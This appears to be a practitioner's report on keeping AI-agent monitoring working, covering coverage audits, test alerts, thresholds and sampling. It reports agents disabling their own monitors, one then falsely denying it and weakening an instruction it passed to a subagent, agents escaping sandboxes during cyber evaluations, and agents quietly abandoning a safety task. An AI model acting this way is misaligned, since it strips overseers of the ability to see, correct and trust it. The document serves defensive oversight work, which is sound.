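If a monitor averages ten alerts a week, a silent week raises the probability that it has failed from 1% to 99.6%, which is a good reason to investigate. The probability rises only to 1.1% if the monitor averages one alert every ten weeks. Critical alerts are usually rare, so their absence is the least informative. A steady stream of false alarms is useful here because it shows that at least part of the system is running.

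Partial outages are harder to notice. If a monitor raises about 1,000 alerts a month, the monthly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 32. A workload that normally produces 2% of the alerts could lose its monitoring completely, and the 20 missing alerts would not stand out in the total.

### Anthropic's eleven-month outage

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which quotes Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review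 mechanisms". These classifiers look for misuse by people instead of misconduct by agents, but a monitor of agents could fail in the same way.

About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, a Russian account, gives the same dates and totals, but sources describe the 133 million items differently. The Next Web calls them exchanges, iXBT calls them messages in its headline and dialogues in its text, and a commentary titled *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* calls them conversations. One conversation can contain many exchanges, so the number of conversations may have been much smaller than 133 million.

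Because Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, it could have Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potentially dual-use content, meaning information with both harmless and harmful applications. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

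That may well be right, but the rescan is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it could find only misuse that Sonnet 5 recognised. Staff also read few of the red-teaming transcripts. If the 30 they read came from the 378 that the model flagged, about 35 of the 378 could still be harmful, even though staff found nothing harmful in the 30. Those transcripts deserve attention because, as The Next Web reports, Anthropic believes a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors during this period, including in a red-teaming role.

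The outage was still going on in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report. That report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so it did not examine whether the safeguards there were working. Anthropic now believes the risk at that time was low, which it originally assessed as very low. It also believes the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems elsewhere that it doesn't know about.

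This weakens any argument that relies on the absence of alerts. Anthropic's case that its models pose little risk rests partly on its automated monitoring of transcripts. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company did not notice its models' unintended internet access during cybersecurity evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review.

### Why OpenAI's coverage figures differ

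In March 2026, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In October, CNA reported an outside estimate that about 75 to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. Both figures could be correct, because they describe different traffic at different times.

The lower estimate comes from METR and Redwood Research's three-week exercise at OpenAI. The two organisations examined the system as it existed on and before 21 July, using OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's instructions and settings (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). According to Cross (2026), *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, the estimate covers internal agents that reached OpenAI's models through the Responses API, an interface through which software sends requests to them. For Codex,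 the corresponding figure was 99.2%.

| Figure | Date | Share of what? | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | March 2026 | Internal coding traffic | Traffic that OpenAI said it monitored |
| 99.2% | Up to 21 July 2026 | Internal Codex traffic | Traffic eligible for monitoring |
| 75–94% | Up to 21 July 2026 | Internal agent traffic through the Responses API, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | Traffic eligible for monitoring |
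| About 90% | May to July 2026 | Codex traffic due for monitoring | Traffic the monitor actually reviewed |

The first two rows are the closest comparison. They differ by only 0.7 percentage points, but the unmonitored share is eight times as large in the second. Some of that difference may come from how OpenAI and the outside researchers defined coding traffic, so the 75 to 94% estimate doesn't show that OpenAI's March statement was false. The estimate does show that near-complete coverage of coding agents was a poor guide to coverage of other agents. If the wider total includes Codex traffic, coverage of everything else must have been lower than the overall figure. Cross notes that the range could be too high or too low.

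Eligible traffic is the traffic the system was supposed to review. If 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible and the monitor reviewed about 90% of that, it reviewed about 89% of all Codex traffic. If the monitor also missed about 10% of eligible Responses API traffic, it would have reviewed between 68 and 85% of all Responses API traffic, but the 10% figure comes from Codex alone and may not apply elsewhere.

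These figures don't describe OpenAI's current system. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) quotes METR as saying the work did not establish "the expanded system's current coverage". OpenAI's more recent claim that it monitors all internal Codex use needs the same kind of check.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Agents themselves can also switch off monitoring. OpenAI disclosed two cases from October 2026, both during routine programming work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) notes that neither agent was attacking anything. In the first case, mentioned earlier, an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol applied a ban on Slack messages to security alerts as well on 3 October. The monitor kept recording findings, but nobody received them. The agent told the user only that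 it had sent no messages.

Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a program's monitoring while changing the program to match a reference version. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. In those cases, OpenAI was still monitoring the agents but not the software they had launched.

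Another agent had explicitly told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the work to a subagent, it softened the instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate", and both agents then treated the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. A written instruction can weaken each time one agent passes it to another, so an organisation also needs technical limits on what agents can change. The false denial is also a reason to check monitoring from system records instead of asking the agent.

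Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team, and neither run stopped automatically. This may be because the immediate harm was limited. But disabling a monitor also hides whatever happens next, so there is a good argument for rating such cases by how much activity could go unreviewed.

OpenAI responded by specifically instructing Auto-Review, an automated reviewer required for all internal Codex use, to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. The company had already expected Auto-Review to block attempts to get around security measures. Metro Libre's *Dos agentes de OpenAI desactivan la monitorización de desalineación durante pruebas rutinarias* reports that OpenAI is also redesigning its monitoring so that agents cannot change or disable their own monitors in code or settings.

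The company does not yet know whether the agents were following their tasks too eagerly or tended to avoid monitoring in particular. It plans to study this by running paired evaluations, by repeatedly restarting agents from the same point and by examining the models' internal activations. A paired evaluation could, for example, give an agent two versions of a task, one in which a monitor complicates the work and one in which an ordinary component does. An agent that removes both equally often is probably overeager, but there is more reason to worry if it removes the monitor more often.

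Simple permissions may stop an overeager agent, but an agent that wants to avoid monitoring might look for ways around them, so it calls for stronger safeguards. METR argues that a monitoring system must "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from the company's own agents, as reported in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's July monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes.

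### Reconciling the inventory with independent records

To check coverage, an organisation first needs an inventory of every workload that uses a model, including coding tools, evaluations, training runs, contractor platforms and software that agents launch. For each workload, the inventory should list the owner, the monitor and its settings, and the person who approved any exemption. If the organisation deliberately reviews only a sample, it should also record the share it intends to review, so that people can compare this with the share the monitor reviewed.

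Naming an owner prevents confusion about who is responsible, which is a common cause of failure. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes filters that should have kept certain research transcripts out of Anthropic's training data but failed across several generations of models. The causes included misconfigured rules and teams' conflicting assumptions about who was responsible for the filtering.

An inventory compiled from memory will omit whatever people forgot, as Anthropic's February report omitted the feedback platforms. Staff therefore need to compare the inventory with records that neither the monitor nor its owner produces. The servers that run the models are a good source, because they process every request and usually record it for billing or capacity planning. In the invented example below, staff compare those records with the monitor's.

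| Workload | Sessions in server records | Due for monitoring | Reviewed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 100,000 | 99,000 | 89,100 | 89% |
| Other internal agents | 40,000 | 34,000 | 33,000 | 83% |
| Contractor platform | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 150,000 | 133,000 | 122,100 | 81% |

If the monitor's dashboard divides reviewed sessions by sessions due for monitoring, it will show 92% and omit the contractor platform. Someone needs to decide whether the exclusion of the 17,000 sessions that were never due for monitoring was intentional. The 10,900 sessions that were due but not reviewed were missed because of a technical fault.

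Staff need to match individual sessions, because the totals can agree even when the monitor has missed some. For example, a monitor that reviews 950 of 1,000 sessions, 50 of them twice, will report 1,000 reviews. Staff also need to compare the number of steps in each session. If the server recorded 240 model responses and the monitor received 180, the session counts as incomplete.

To make matching easier, an independent service can issue a receipt before each request goes ahead, as *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests. The receipt contains the task's identifier and the version of the settings, and nobody can alter it afterwards. An automated check then looks for receipts without a matching review.

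Staff can also check the inventory of agents against network records. In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for managing incidents in which AI agents breach the controls on them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that the agencies recommend sending any network traffic that agents need through a monitored gateway. If an agent appears in the gateway's log but not in the inventory, the inventory is incomplete.

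Reconciliation can reveal missing activity only if at least one of the records includes it. Work on an outside partner's computers may appear in none of them. The cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic reported took place on partners' computers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. Records that depend on the same setting can also disappear together, as the blocking and classifier logs did in Anthropic's outage.

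### Sending test signals that must reach a person

A test signal is an artificial case that the monitor should always flag, sent regularly along the same route as real traffic. It is deliberately obvious, unlike a seeded case for reviewers, which a reviewer may misjudge. If a test signal gets no response, something in the system is probably broken. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends treating a safeguard as compromised as soon as a test case gets through it.

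A daily signal sent through Anthropic's feedback platforms would probably have exposed the outage within about a day. It had to pass through those platforms because the setting did not affect the classifiers everywhere. Each workload therefore needs its own signals, as does each combination of settings that could change the monitor's behavior.

The test should pass only when a person confirms receiving the alert. In the 3 October case, the monitor was still recording findings, so a test that checked only for a new entry in its records would have passed. If no confirmation arrives in time, a separate system should contact someone by a different route, because a fault that blocks the alerts could also block a warning about the fault.

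Test signals are good at finding complete failures but slow to find partial ones. If a monitor randomly loses a share *d* of its sessions, the chance that *k* signals all get through is (1 − *d*)^*k*. To have a 95% chance of detecting a 10% loss, staff need 29 signals, which takes about four weeks at one a day. A 1% loss takes 299 signals, or about ten months. Sending signals every hour reduces these times to 29 hours and about 12.5 days.

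Short test signals, even if sent hourly, will miss a fault that affects only long sessions. Reconciliation is better at finding such losses, but test signals also check the final steps between the monitor and a person. Most people would soon tire of hourly pages and might start ignoring real alerts. A workable compromise is for software to check most of the signals and for one per shift to go to the person on duty.

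### Protecting the records and controlling changes

Anthropic could investigate its outage only because the raw transcripts survived. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, in another incident an agent not covered by the company's after-the-fact monitoring deleted a large number of tasks, and staff could not establish what it had intended because logs were missing. The commentary recommends that logging continue whatever happens to the blocking. The logs should also be append-only, meaning agents can add entries but not change or delete them.

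People still need to look at the records when nothing seems wrong. The same commentary describes an Anthropic experiment in which several agents quietly stopped pursuing part of a safety research task while automated scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone who thought progress was slow opened the agents' shared notebook and found their decision written there.

The monitor's settings need a record of their own. A version should include everything that affects what the monitor does:

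- the model and its instructions
- the data it receives
- the threshold
- the people who get its alerts

Each score should include the version number of the monitor that produced it. A separate process can then check that the settings in use match the approved ones by comparing fingerprints of the two files. A fingerprint is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. The settings file should include the alert recipients, because a monitor can have the right model and threshold but nobody to notify.

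A matching fingerprint confirms only that the settings are the approved ones. In Anthropic's outage, the setting was legitimate for internal use, and the mistake was to apply it to contractors. To catch such mistakes, reviewers also need to see where each exemption applies. Expiry dates would also help. If each exemption lapsed after 30 days unless somebody renewed it, one like Anthropic's would have come up for review about eleven times.

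Agents may propose changes to a monitor, but a person should approve each change before it takes effect. The approver should be someone other than the user who assigned the task, and should read the changed lines themselves, because Astra's report on its work did not mention the monitor's removal. The same rule should cover the automated tests that check that monitoring is on. If an agent can edit both the monitoring code and its tests, the tests may still pass after the monitoring is removed.

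No company could have people check every change this way when agents write so much of its code. Claude, for example, writes a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, The Next Web reports. Engineers can reduce the work by keeping the monitoring code in a small, separate set of files and requiring human approval only for changes to those files. An automated reviewer such as Auto-Review can look for changes elsewhere that would affect monitoring. After every approved change, staff should send new test signals and check coverage again. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI: vulnerabilità nel sistema di monitoraggio AI*, METR and Redwood Research similarly advised OpenAI to confirm that monitoring really takes place, reassess the system periodically and isolate it better from the agents.

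### Stopping workloads without monitoring

Finding a gap takes time, and agents may keep working while people investigate. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI intends to demand a safety case for the monitoring of each type of workload, and its systems will shut down those that don't meet the standard. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For monitoring, the evidence could include the latest reconciliation, test signal results and the approved version of the settings.

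The simplest place to enforce such a rule is the server that runs the model. The server can refuse requests from a workload until the monitor confirms that it is receiving the transcripts. This also covers agents launched by other agents, because their requests go through the server too. Anthropic is building controls there to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents, but that phrase doesn't specify the total that "most" is measured against or the share that remains unmonitored.

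The main drawback of halting work when the monitor is down is that a fault in the monitor can stop legitimate work. A monitor that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If every outage halts the whole company, staff will push for exemptions, which could become permanent gaps in monitoring.

An organisation can reduce that pressure by applying the rule more strictly to riskier agents. An agent that has passwords or internet access, or is taking a cybersecurity test, would pause as soon as monitoring failed. An agent editing documents in an isolated environment could continue for 30 minutes while the system saved its transcripts for later review. Engineers also need to decide where each workload can pause safely, because stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could cause damage. Anyone who overrides the rule should have to give a reason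 and an end time, and the server should automatically end the override at that time.

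## Setting thresholds, sampling rates and alert rules

Someone has to set a monitor's threshold, which is how suspicious a transcript must look before a person reads it. The monitor's builders can measure how many bad transcripts each threshold catches and how many false alarms it raises. Whoever chooses the threshold must also judge how much harm a missed case would do and how much review the organisation will pay for.

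Suppose the monitor's score is a calibrated probability *p* that a transcript is bad. A review costs *c*, the avoidable loss from a bad transcript is *L*, and *d* is the probability that a review prevents that loss. A review is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

so the threshold is *c* / (*dL*). If a three-minute review costs $5, the avoidable loss is $10,000 and a review prevents it half the time, the threshold is 0.001. A transcript with a 0.4% chance of being bad is worth reading, because the expected saving is $20. One with a 0.05% chance is not, because the expected saving is only $2.50.

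At this threshold, 999 out of 1,000 transcripts that only just qualify for review will be harmless. Many false alarms therefore don't prove that a threshold is too low.

### When the probability or the loss is wrong

If the monitor's scores are ten times too high, a transcript scored 0.001 has a true probability of 0.0001, and people spend $5 on a review that saves an expected 50 cents. If the scores are ten times too low, a transcript with a true probability of 0.005 is scored 0.0005, and nobody reads it, although a review would save an expected $25.

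Engineers can correct a uniform error in the scores by moving the threshold, but errors often differ between workloads. If the scores are right for coding agents and ten times too low for research agents, a shared threshold of 0.001 flags research transcripts only when their true probability reaches 0.01. Checking calibration at such low scores also takes many labels. If people label 3,000 transcripts scored around 0.001 and find three bad ones, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0002 to 0.003.

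The loss is often harder to estimate than the probability. An agent that reads a password file might cause $1,000 of extra work or contribute to a $100 million breach. With the same review cost and *d*, those losses give thresholds of 0.01 and 0.0000001. If 50 transcripts in a million are bad, the average transcript has a 0.00005 probability of being bad, so the lower threshold would send practically everything to a reviewer.

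People can still use the rule in reverse, to work out the loss that a threshold implies. A threshold *t* makes sense only if the avoidable loss is about *c* / (*dt*), so a threshold of 0.01 implies a loss of about $1,000. Managers who can't estimate the loss from a leaked customer database can usually say whether it would exceed $1,000. For some actions, it is simpler to have a person review every case, whatever the score. Disabling a monitor is a good candidate, because the loss from the activity it would have recorded can't be estimated.

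The estimate of *L* should also include the value of what reviewers learn from a case. The first example of a new kind of misconduct may lead to a fix that prevents many later cases, so it can be worth reading even if the agent did no damage.

### A week with 40 hours of review

The number of available reviewers often determines the threshold. In a hypothetical week with 1,000,000 transcripts, 50 of them bad, a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.5% false alarm rate would catch 45 bad transcripts and flag about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,045 flags would be correct, because bad transcripts are so rare. Reviewing every flag at three minutes each would take about 252 hours, which is more than six people working full time that week.

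With only 40 hours, reviewers can read 800 flagged transcripts. If the monitor still caught 45 bad transcripts, at most 755 flags could be false alarms, so the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to below 0.08%. Raising the threshold would lower the rate, but the monitor would also miss more bad transcripts. We can estimate how many by assuming that the scores of bad and harmless transcripts follow bell curves of equal width on some scale. Under that assumption, the monitor's recall and false alarm rate at one threshold determine both rates at every other threshold.

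| Review hours | Threshold (probability) | Flags | False alarm rate | Recall | Bad transcripts missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 252 | 0.0006 | 5,045 | 0.50% | 90% | 5 | 0.9% |
| 173 | 0.001 | 3,453 | 0.34% | 88% | 6 | 1.3% |
| 40 | 0.006 | 800 | 0.076% | 75% | 12 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.029 | 200 | 0.017% | 61% | 20 | 15% |

A real monitor's scores may not follow bell curves, so its owner needs to measure these trade-offs on labelled cases, but the pattern is typical. If a review costs $5 and the avoidable loss is $10,000, the right threshold is 0.001, which requires 173 hours of review. The 40-hour limit raises the threshold to 0.006, which would be right only if the avoidable loss were about $1,700.

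The reviewers would probably welcome the change, because their queue shrinks and precision rises fivefold. But the monitor also misses about seven more transcripts a week, or 380 a year, and no dashboard shows these misses. An engineer who raises the threshold to clear a backlog has therefore accepted a risk on the organisation's behalf, perhaps without realising it. Someone with authority over both the risk and the review budget should see the expected loss of recall and either approve it or pay for more review.

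Reviewers can't realistically work fast enough to read every flag. Reading all 5,045 in 40 hours would leave less than 30 seconds for each, and even three minutes may be too little. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose AI agents handle new clients. A reviewer there may have to decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen also warn that security analysts who face thousands of alerts a day routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout.

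A second automated review can preserve more recall than a higher threshold. Suppose it removes 85% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the correct flags. The 5,045 flags become about 793, which fit into 40 hours, and overall recall is 85.5% instead of the 75% with a higher threshold. The rates for the second review are invented, and an organisation would have to measure how many bad transcripts its own filter drops. The second review can add little computation if it runs only on flagged cases. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach to cut the computing overhead of its classifiers for harmful requests from 23% to about 1%.

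The expected number of flags should also stay somewhat below reviewers' capacity. If they can read 800 flags a week and the monitor raises 800 on average, a busy week creates a backlog that they have no spare time to clear.

### Thresholds for different kinds of work

A threshold that works for office tasks can be useless where legitimate work looks like misconduct. Anthropic's cyber classifiers block potentially dangerous hacking, but the company doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they would flag too much. After its models broke into outside systems during these evaluations, Anthropic (2026) ran the classifiers on the transcripts of the three main incidents. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When the classifiers scored only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each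 transcript.

Those flags would have stopped all three incidents, but would probably have stopped harmless exercises too. Leaving the classifiers off was reasonable, but the evaluations then needed a monitor that could distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anyone else. Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to escape a sandbox. It reports that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, but it ran the test itself, on cases it already knew about.

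Longer sessions are also more likely to contain a false alarm, and a single flagged turn is enough for the cyber classifiers to end a session. If a monitor has a false alarm rate of *f* per turn and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. At a rate of 0.1%, that chance is 2% for 20 turns and 86% for 2,000. One of the transcripts in the Anthropic incidents contained more than 2,000 actions, so a rule that works for short sessions could interrupt most sessions of that length.

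Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an automatic mode with a milder response. Its classifier blocks a single action, gives the agent the reason and lets it try something else, so a false alarm blocks one action instead of ending the whole session. After three denials in a row, the software asks the user what to do. In Anthropic's test, this classifier would have stopped the harmful behaviour in two of the three incidents but mostly failed in the third.

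### Sampling rates

Where reviewing every transcript costs too much, the monitor's owner must choose a sampling rate. Anthropic's automated review sampled some traffic at 0.2%, according to Diario TI's report on the company's August 2026 Risk Report, which uses data up to 15 July. If the monitor samples each transcript independently at rate *s*, the chance that it reads at least one of an incident's *k* transcripts is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

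| Sampling rate | Incident of 1 transcript | 10 transcripts | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99% |

At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the monitor has an 18% chance of reading at least one transcript from an incident spread over 100 transcripts. If it flags 90% of the bad transcripts it reads, the chance of at least one flag is about 16%. Raising the sampling rate to 3% would give it a 95% chance of reading at least one.

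Many serious incidents involve far fewer transcripts. The four incidents that Anthropic found in its cybersecurity evaluations consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If each run counts as one transcript and the 0.2% sampling rate applied to all seven, the chance of sampling at least one was about 1.4%.

The calculation also assumes that the software samples each transcript independently. If it selects whole projects instead, and an incident's 100 transcripts all belong to one project, the chance of reading any of them is 0.2%, not 18%. But selecting whole projects lets the monitor review all of an agent's work together, which can reveal misconduct that looks innocent in any single transcript. An organisation could sample some traffic by transcript and some by project.

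An organisation can also use the threshold rule to help decide whether to sample transcripts or review them all. Suppose an automated review costs 2 cents, 50 transcripts in a million are bad, recall is 90% and *dL* is $5,000. Reviewing one more transcript has an expected benefit of about 22 cents. It costs an average of 4.5 cents, including 2.5 cents for human review of false alarms, so the organisation should review everything. A low sampling rate therefore implies that the agents are much safer than in this example, that the possible losses are much smaller or that somebody set the budget without considering either.

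Srikumar and Nguyen think that last explanation is the usual one, and compare it to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. They recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily, so an agent checking loan applications would get more attention than one summarising meetings. This is sensible, provided people judge an agent's risk by what it can reach as well as by its assigned task. Anthropic's evaluations, for example, were supposed to have no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them access.

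A filter that takes little compute can also direct review to where it is most useful. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, the filter for signs of internet access passed about 1.9% of them to Claude. That filtered set contained all four known incidents, while a random sample of the same size would have had a 1.9% chance of including any particular transcript. But a filter misses whatever its designers didn't think to look for, so a random sample of the remaining traffic also needs review.

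Recording only a sample of agents' activity is riskier than recording all of it and reviewing a sample, because an organisation with full records can go back and review them when it discovers a problem, as Anthropic did. Srikumar and Nguyen nevertheless recommend against recording every reasoning step and tool call, because storing and processing them can become impractical, and cybersecurity teams often record only one network packet in 1,000. An organisation that can't afford complete logs for every agent can keep them for the riskiest agents and keep shorter logs for the rest.

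### Severity levels, paging hours and response times

Alert rules determine which flags wait in a queue, which ones wake somebody up and which ones stop the agent. These decisions should take into account the size of the possible loss as well as its likelihood. A 1% chance of losing $1 million has an expected cost of $10,000, compared with $500 for a 50% chance of losing $1,000, so the less likely loss deserves the quicker response.

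OpenAI's March 2026 system sorted alerts by severity. AINews reports that about 1,000 conversations, many of them from internal tests, triggered moderate alerts and went to human reviewers. None reached the highest level, which the company reserves for rare, high-stakes cases such as coherent scheming. This could mean no such case occurred, or the monitor failed to recognise one. Testing the monitor on seeded cases that clearly meet the definition of the highest level would help OpenAI tell which.

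Severe alerts are useful only if somebody is available to respond. OpenAI, as described earlier, pages people at night only for training of its most advanced models. Staff who work nine to five from Monday to Friday are on duty for 40 of the week's 168 hours. If alerts arrive evenly through the week, 76% come when nobody is working. These wait an average of 20 hours for staff to return, and one that arrives just after five on Friday waits 64 hours.

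Waiting until working hours to page people could cancel the benefit of early detection. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the alert came more than 30 hours before the breach. But the incident began in evaluations, where the current rules limit paging to working hours. A similar alert on a Friday evening could go unread until after the breach, unless it was one of the critical alerts that pause the workload automatically.

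OpenAI limits pages because of false alarms, which are a real problem. In the hypothetical week of 1,000,000 transcripts, about 760,000 arrive outside working hours if activity is constant. If the engineer on call can tolerate two false pages a week in those hours, the paging rule can raise a false alarm on at most 1 transcript in 380,000. That is nearly 300 times stricter than the rate that filled 40 hours of daytime review. A rule this strict will miss many cases that the ordinary queue would catch.

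Automatic pauses make the response to an alert less dependent on someone being awake. The threshold rule applies to them too, with *c* as the cost of the pause. If pausing a training run costs $20,000, the possible loss is $5 million and a pause prevents it 80% of the time, pausing is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. Under OpenAI's planned safeguard, which would pause activity after 30 minutes without a response, a false alarm during the day would take up a few minutes of someone's time. If nobody is on duty at night, every critical alert during those hours would cause a pause, so the company still has to keep false alarms rare or pay for night staff.

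The length of the delay also affects which flags are worth reading. Suppose the loss that a review can still prevent halves every 12 hours. A review 15 minutes after the action can then prevent 99% of the initial amount, one after 15 hours 42%, and one after three days less than 2%. Some incidents leave even less time. Srikumar and Nguyen report that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

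METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal version of the report. According to Diario TI, the review found that human checks at Anthropic ran days behind. With a delay that long, lowering the threshold mostly gives reviewers more cases to read after the damage is done. Faster review would do more good, although late review can still reveal a pattern and prevent the next incident.

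The organisation also needs to set how often the monitor runs. If it runs only at the end of each turn, there is no fixed limit on how long an action can go unchecked, because a turn can last for hours. METR and Redwood Research found this weakness in OpenAI's July system, and the company's planned checks at least every 30 minutes would limit the delay. Response targets should be measured from the agent's action, because a team that measures from the alert can meet a 15-minute target even if the monitor took a day to raise the alert.

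### What the monitor is shown

A monitor with a fixed threshold can flag very different shares of actions depending on what it reads. In the Mythos 5 incident mentioned earlier, in which the model published a malicious software package, the monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when that reasoning was hidden, according to METR's figures in Diario TI.

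Anthropic's own tests point to the same problem. Its new monitors that read reasoning after the fact would have caught the other incidents but missed this one. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to judge that the actions did no real harm. In a related experiment, Anthropic took each piece of evidence from the session of another model involved in the incidents and showed it in isolation to a separate copy of that model. The copy interpreted 66% of the evidence as a sign that the internet was real, compared with 31% in the original session. The copy lacked the rest of the context as well as the earlier reasoning, so the missing reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

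Removing reasoning from every monitor's input because of one incident would be a mistake. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agents attempted a second task alongside their assigned one, and a monitor had to detect it. PulseAugur's *AI monitorability research shows reasoning traces boost detection of surreptitious behavior*, a machine-written summary of METR's early work, reports that access to reasoning helped. Both results are plausible, since reasoning can reveal a plan that the actions alone don't show but can also contain a persuasive excuse.

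The 1% and 50% figures also don't include the false alarm rate. If the monitor without reasoning flags half of all harmless actions too, it is useless at that threshold. The share of actions flagged also differs from recall for whole incidents, because a single flag in a long session may be enough to alert someone.

Before choosing the monitor's inputs, its owner can run each version on the same set of transcripts already known to be bad or harmless. The comparison is fairest when thresholds are set to give every version the same false alarm rate and recall is measured separately for each kind of misconduct. The test set needs cases where the agent explains its conduct convincingly and cases where its intent is visible only in its reasoning.

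A team can also run two versions of a monitor and flag a transcript if either one does. If one has 80% recall and the other 70%, together they catch between 80% and 100% of bad transcripts. If their false alarm rates are 0.3% and 0.4%, the combined rate is between 0.4% and 0.7%. At the upper end, a million transcripts would produce about 7,000 false alarms, so the team may need to raise the thresholds to fit the available review hours, which could lose some of the added recall.

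### A record for every setting

People can't judge a setting later unless they know what it was meant to achieve. Each setting therefore needs a record of its value, the reason for that value, the expected errors, the approver and the next review date. The entries below are invented, and the first uses the 40-hour example.

| Setting and value | Reason | Expected errors | Approver | Next review |
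|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag coding transcripts at a probability of 0.006 or more | 40 hours of review a week | 12 of 50 bad transcripts missed and 762 false alarms a week | Head of security | 1 February 2027 |
| Review 1% of transcripts from document agents | No passwords or internet access | 37% chance of reading none of an incident's 100 transcripts | Head of security | 1 March 2027 |
| Page at night only for critical alerts | One engineer on call | Two false pages a week; other alerts wait up to 64 hours | Head of operations | 1 February 2027 |
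| Show the monitor actions and results, without reasoning | Higher recall in the January test at the same false alarm rate | Misses misconduct that only the reasoning reveals | Head of security | 1 April 2027 |

A real record should name the person who approved the setting, because a job title can pass to someone else. It should also give a range for the expected errors and identify the test or audit behind them. An entry such as "low risk" is inadequate because no later result could contradict it. If the recorded estimate is 12 misses a week and an audit produces an estimate of 30, people know the first estimate was wrong or something has changed, and they can reconsider the setting before its review date.

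The reason given for a setting should include the alternative that the approver rejected. "40 hours of review a week" is more informative if the record adds that reviewers would have caught about six more bad transcripts with another 133 hours. Whoever reviews the setting can then check whether that trade-off still makes sense after the team has hired more reviewers or given its agents more access.

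The record also needs entries for alerts that people have switched off and for default settings, since perhaps nobody chose those deliberately. For a workload without paging, it would state how many alerts a month go unread outside the normal queue, how long they wait and who accepted that delay.

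## When and how to recalibrate a monitor

A monitor's recorded error rates hold only for the agents, tasks and monitor version on which somebody measured them. Drift is any later change that makes those measurements unreliable. It has four main causes, which need different remedies:

| What changed | Example | Effect on the scores | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base rate | Agents move to safer work | The ranking holds, but the probabilities are too high | A base-rate correction |
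| The tasks or tools | Coding agents get access to a payments system | The same score can mean a different risk on the new work | Fresh labels and a separate calibration for that work |
| The monitored agent | A new model explains less of what it does | The monitor may lose evidence it relied on | Tests on the new agent's transcripts, then perhaps new inputs or instructions |
| The monitor | The provider updates the model behind it | Scores shift even on old transcripts | A new threshold, set on transcripts that both versions have scored |

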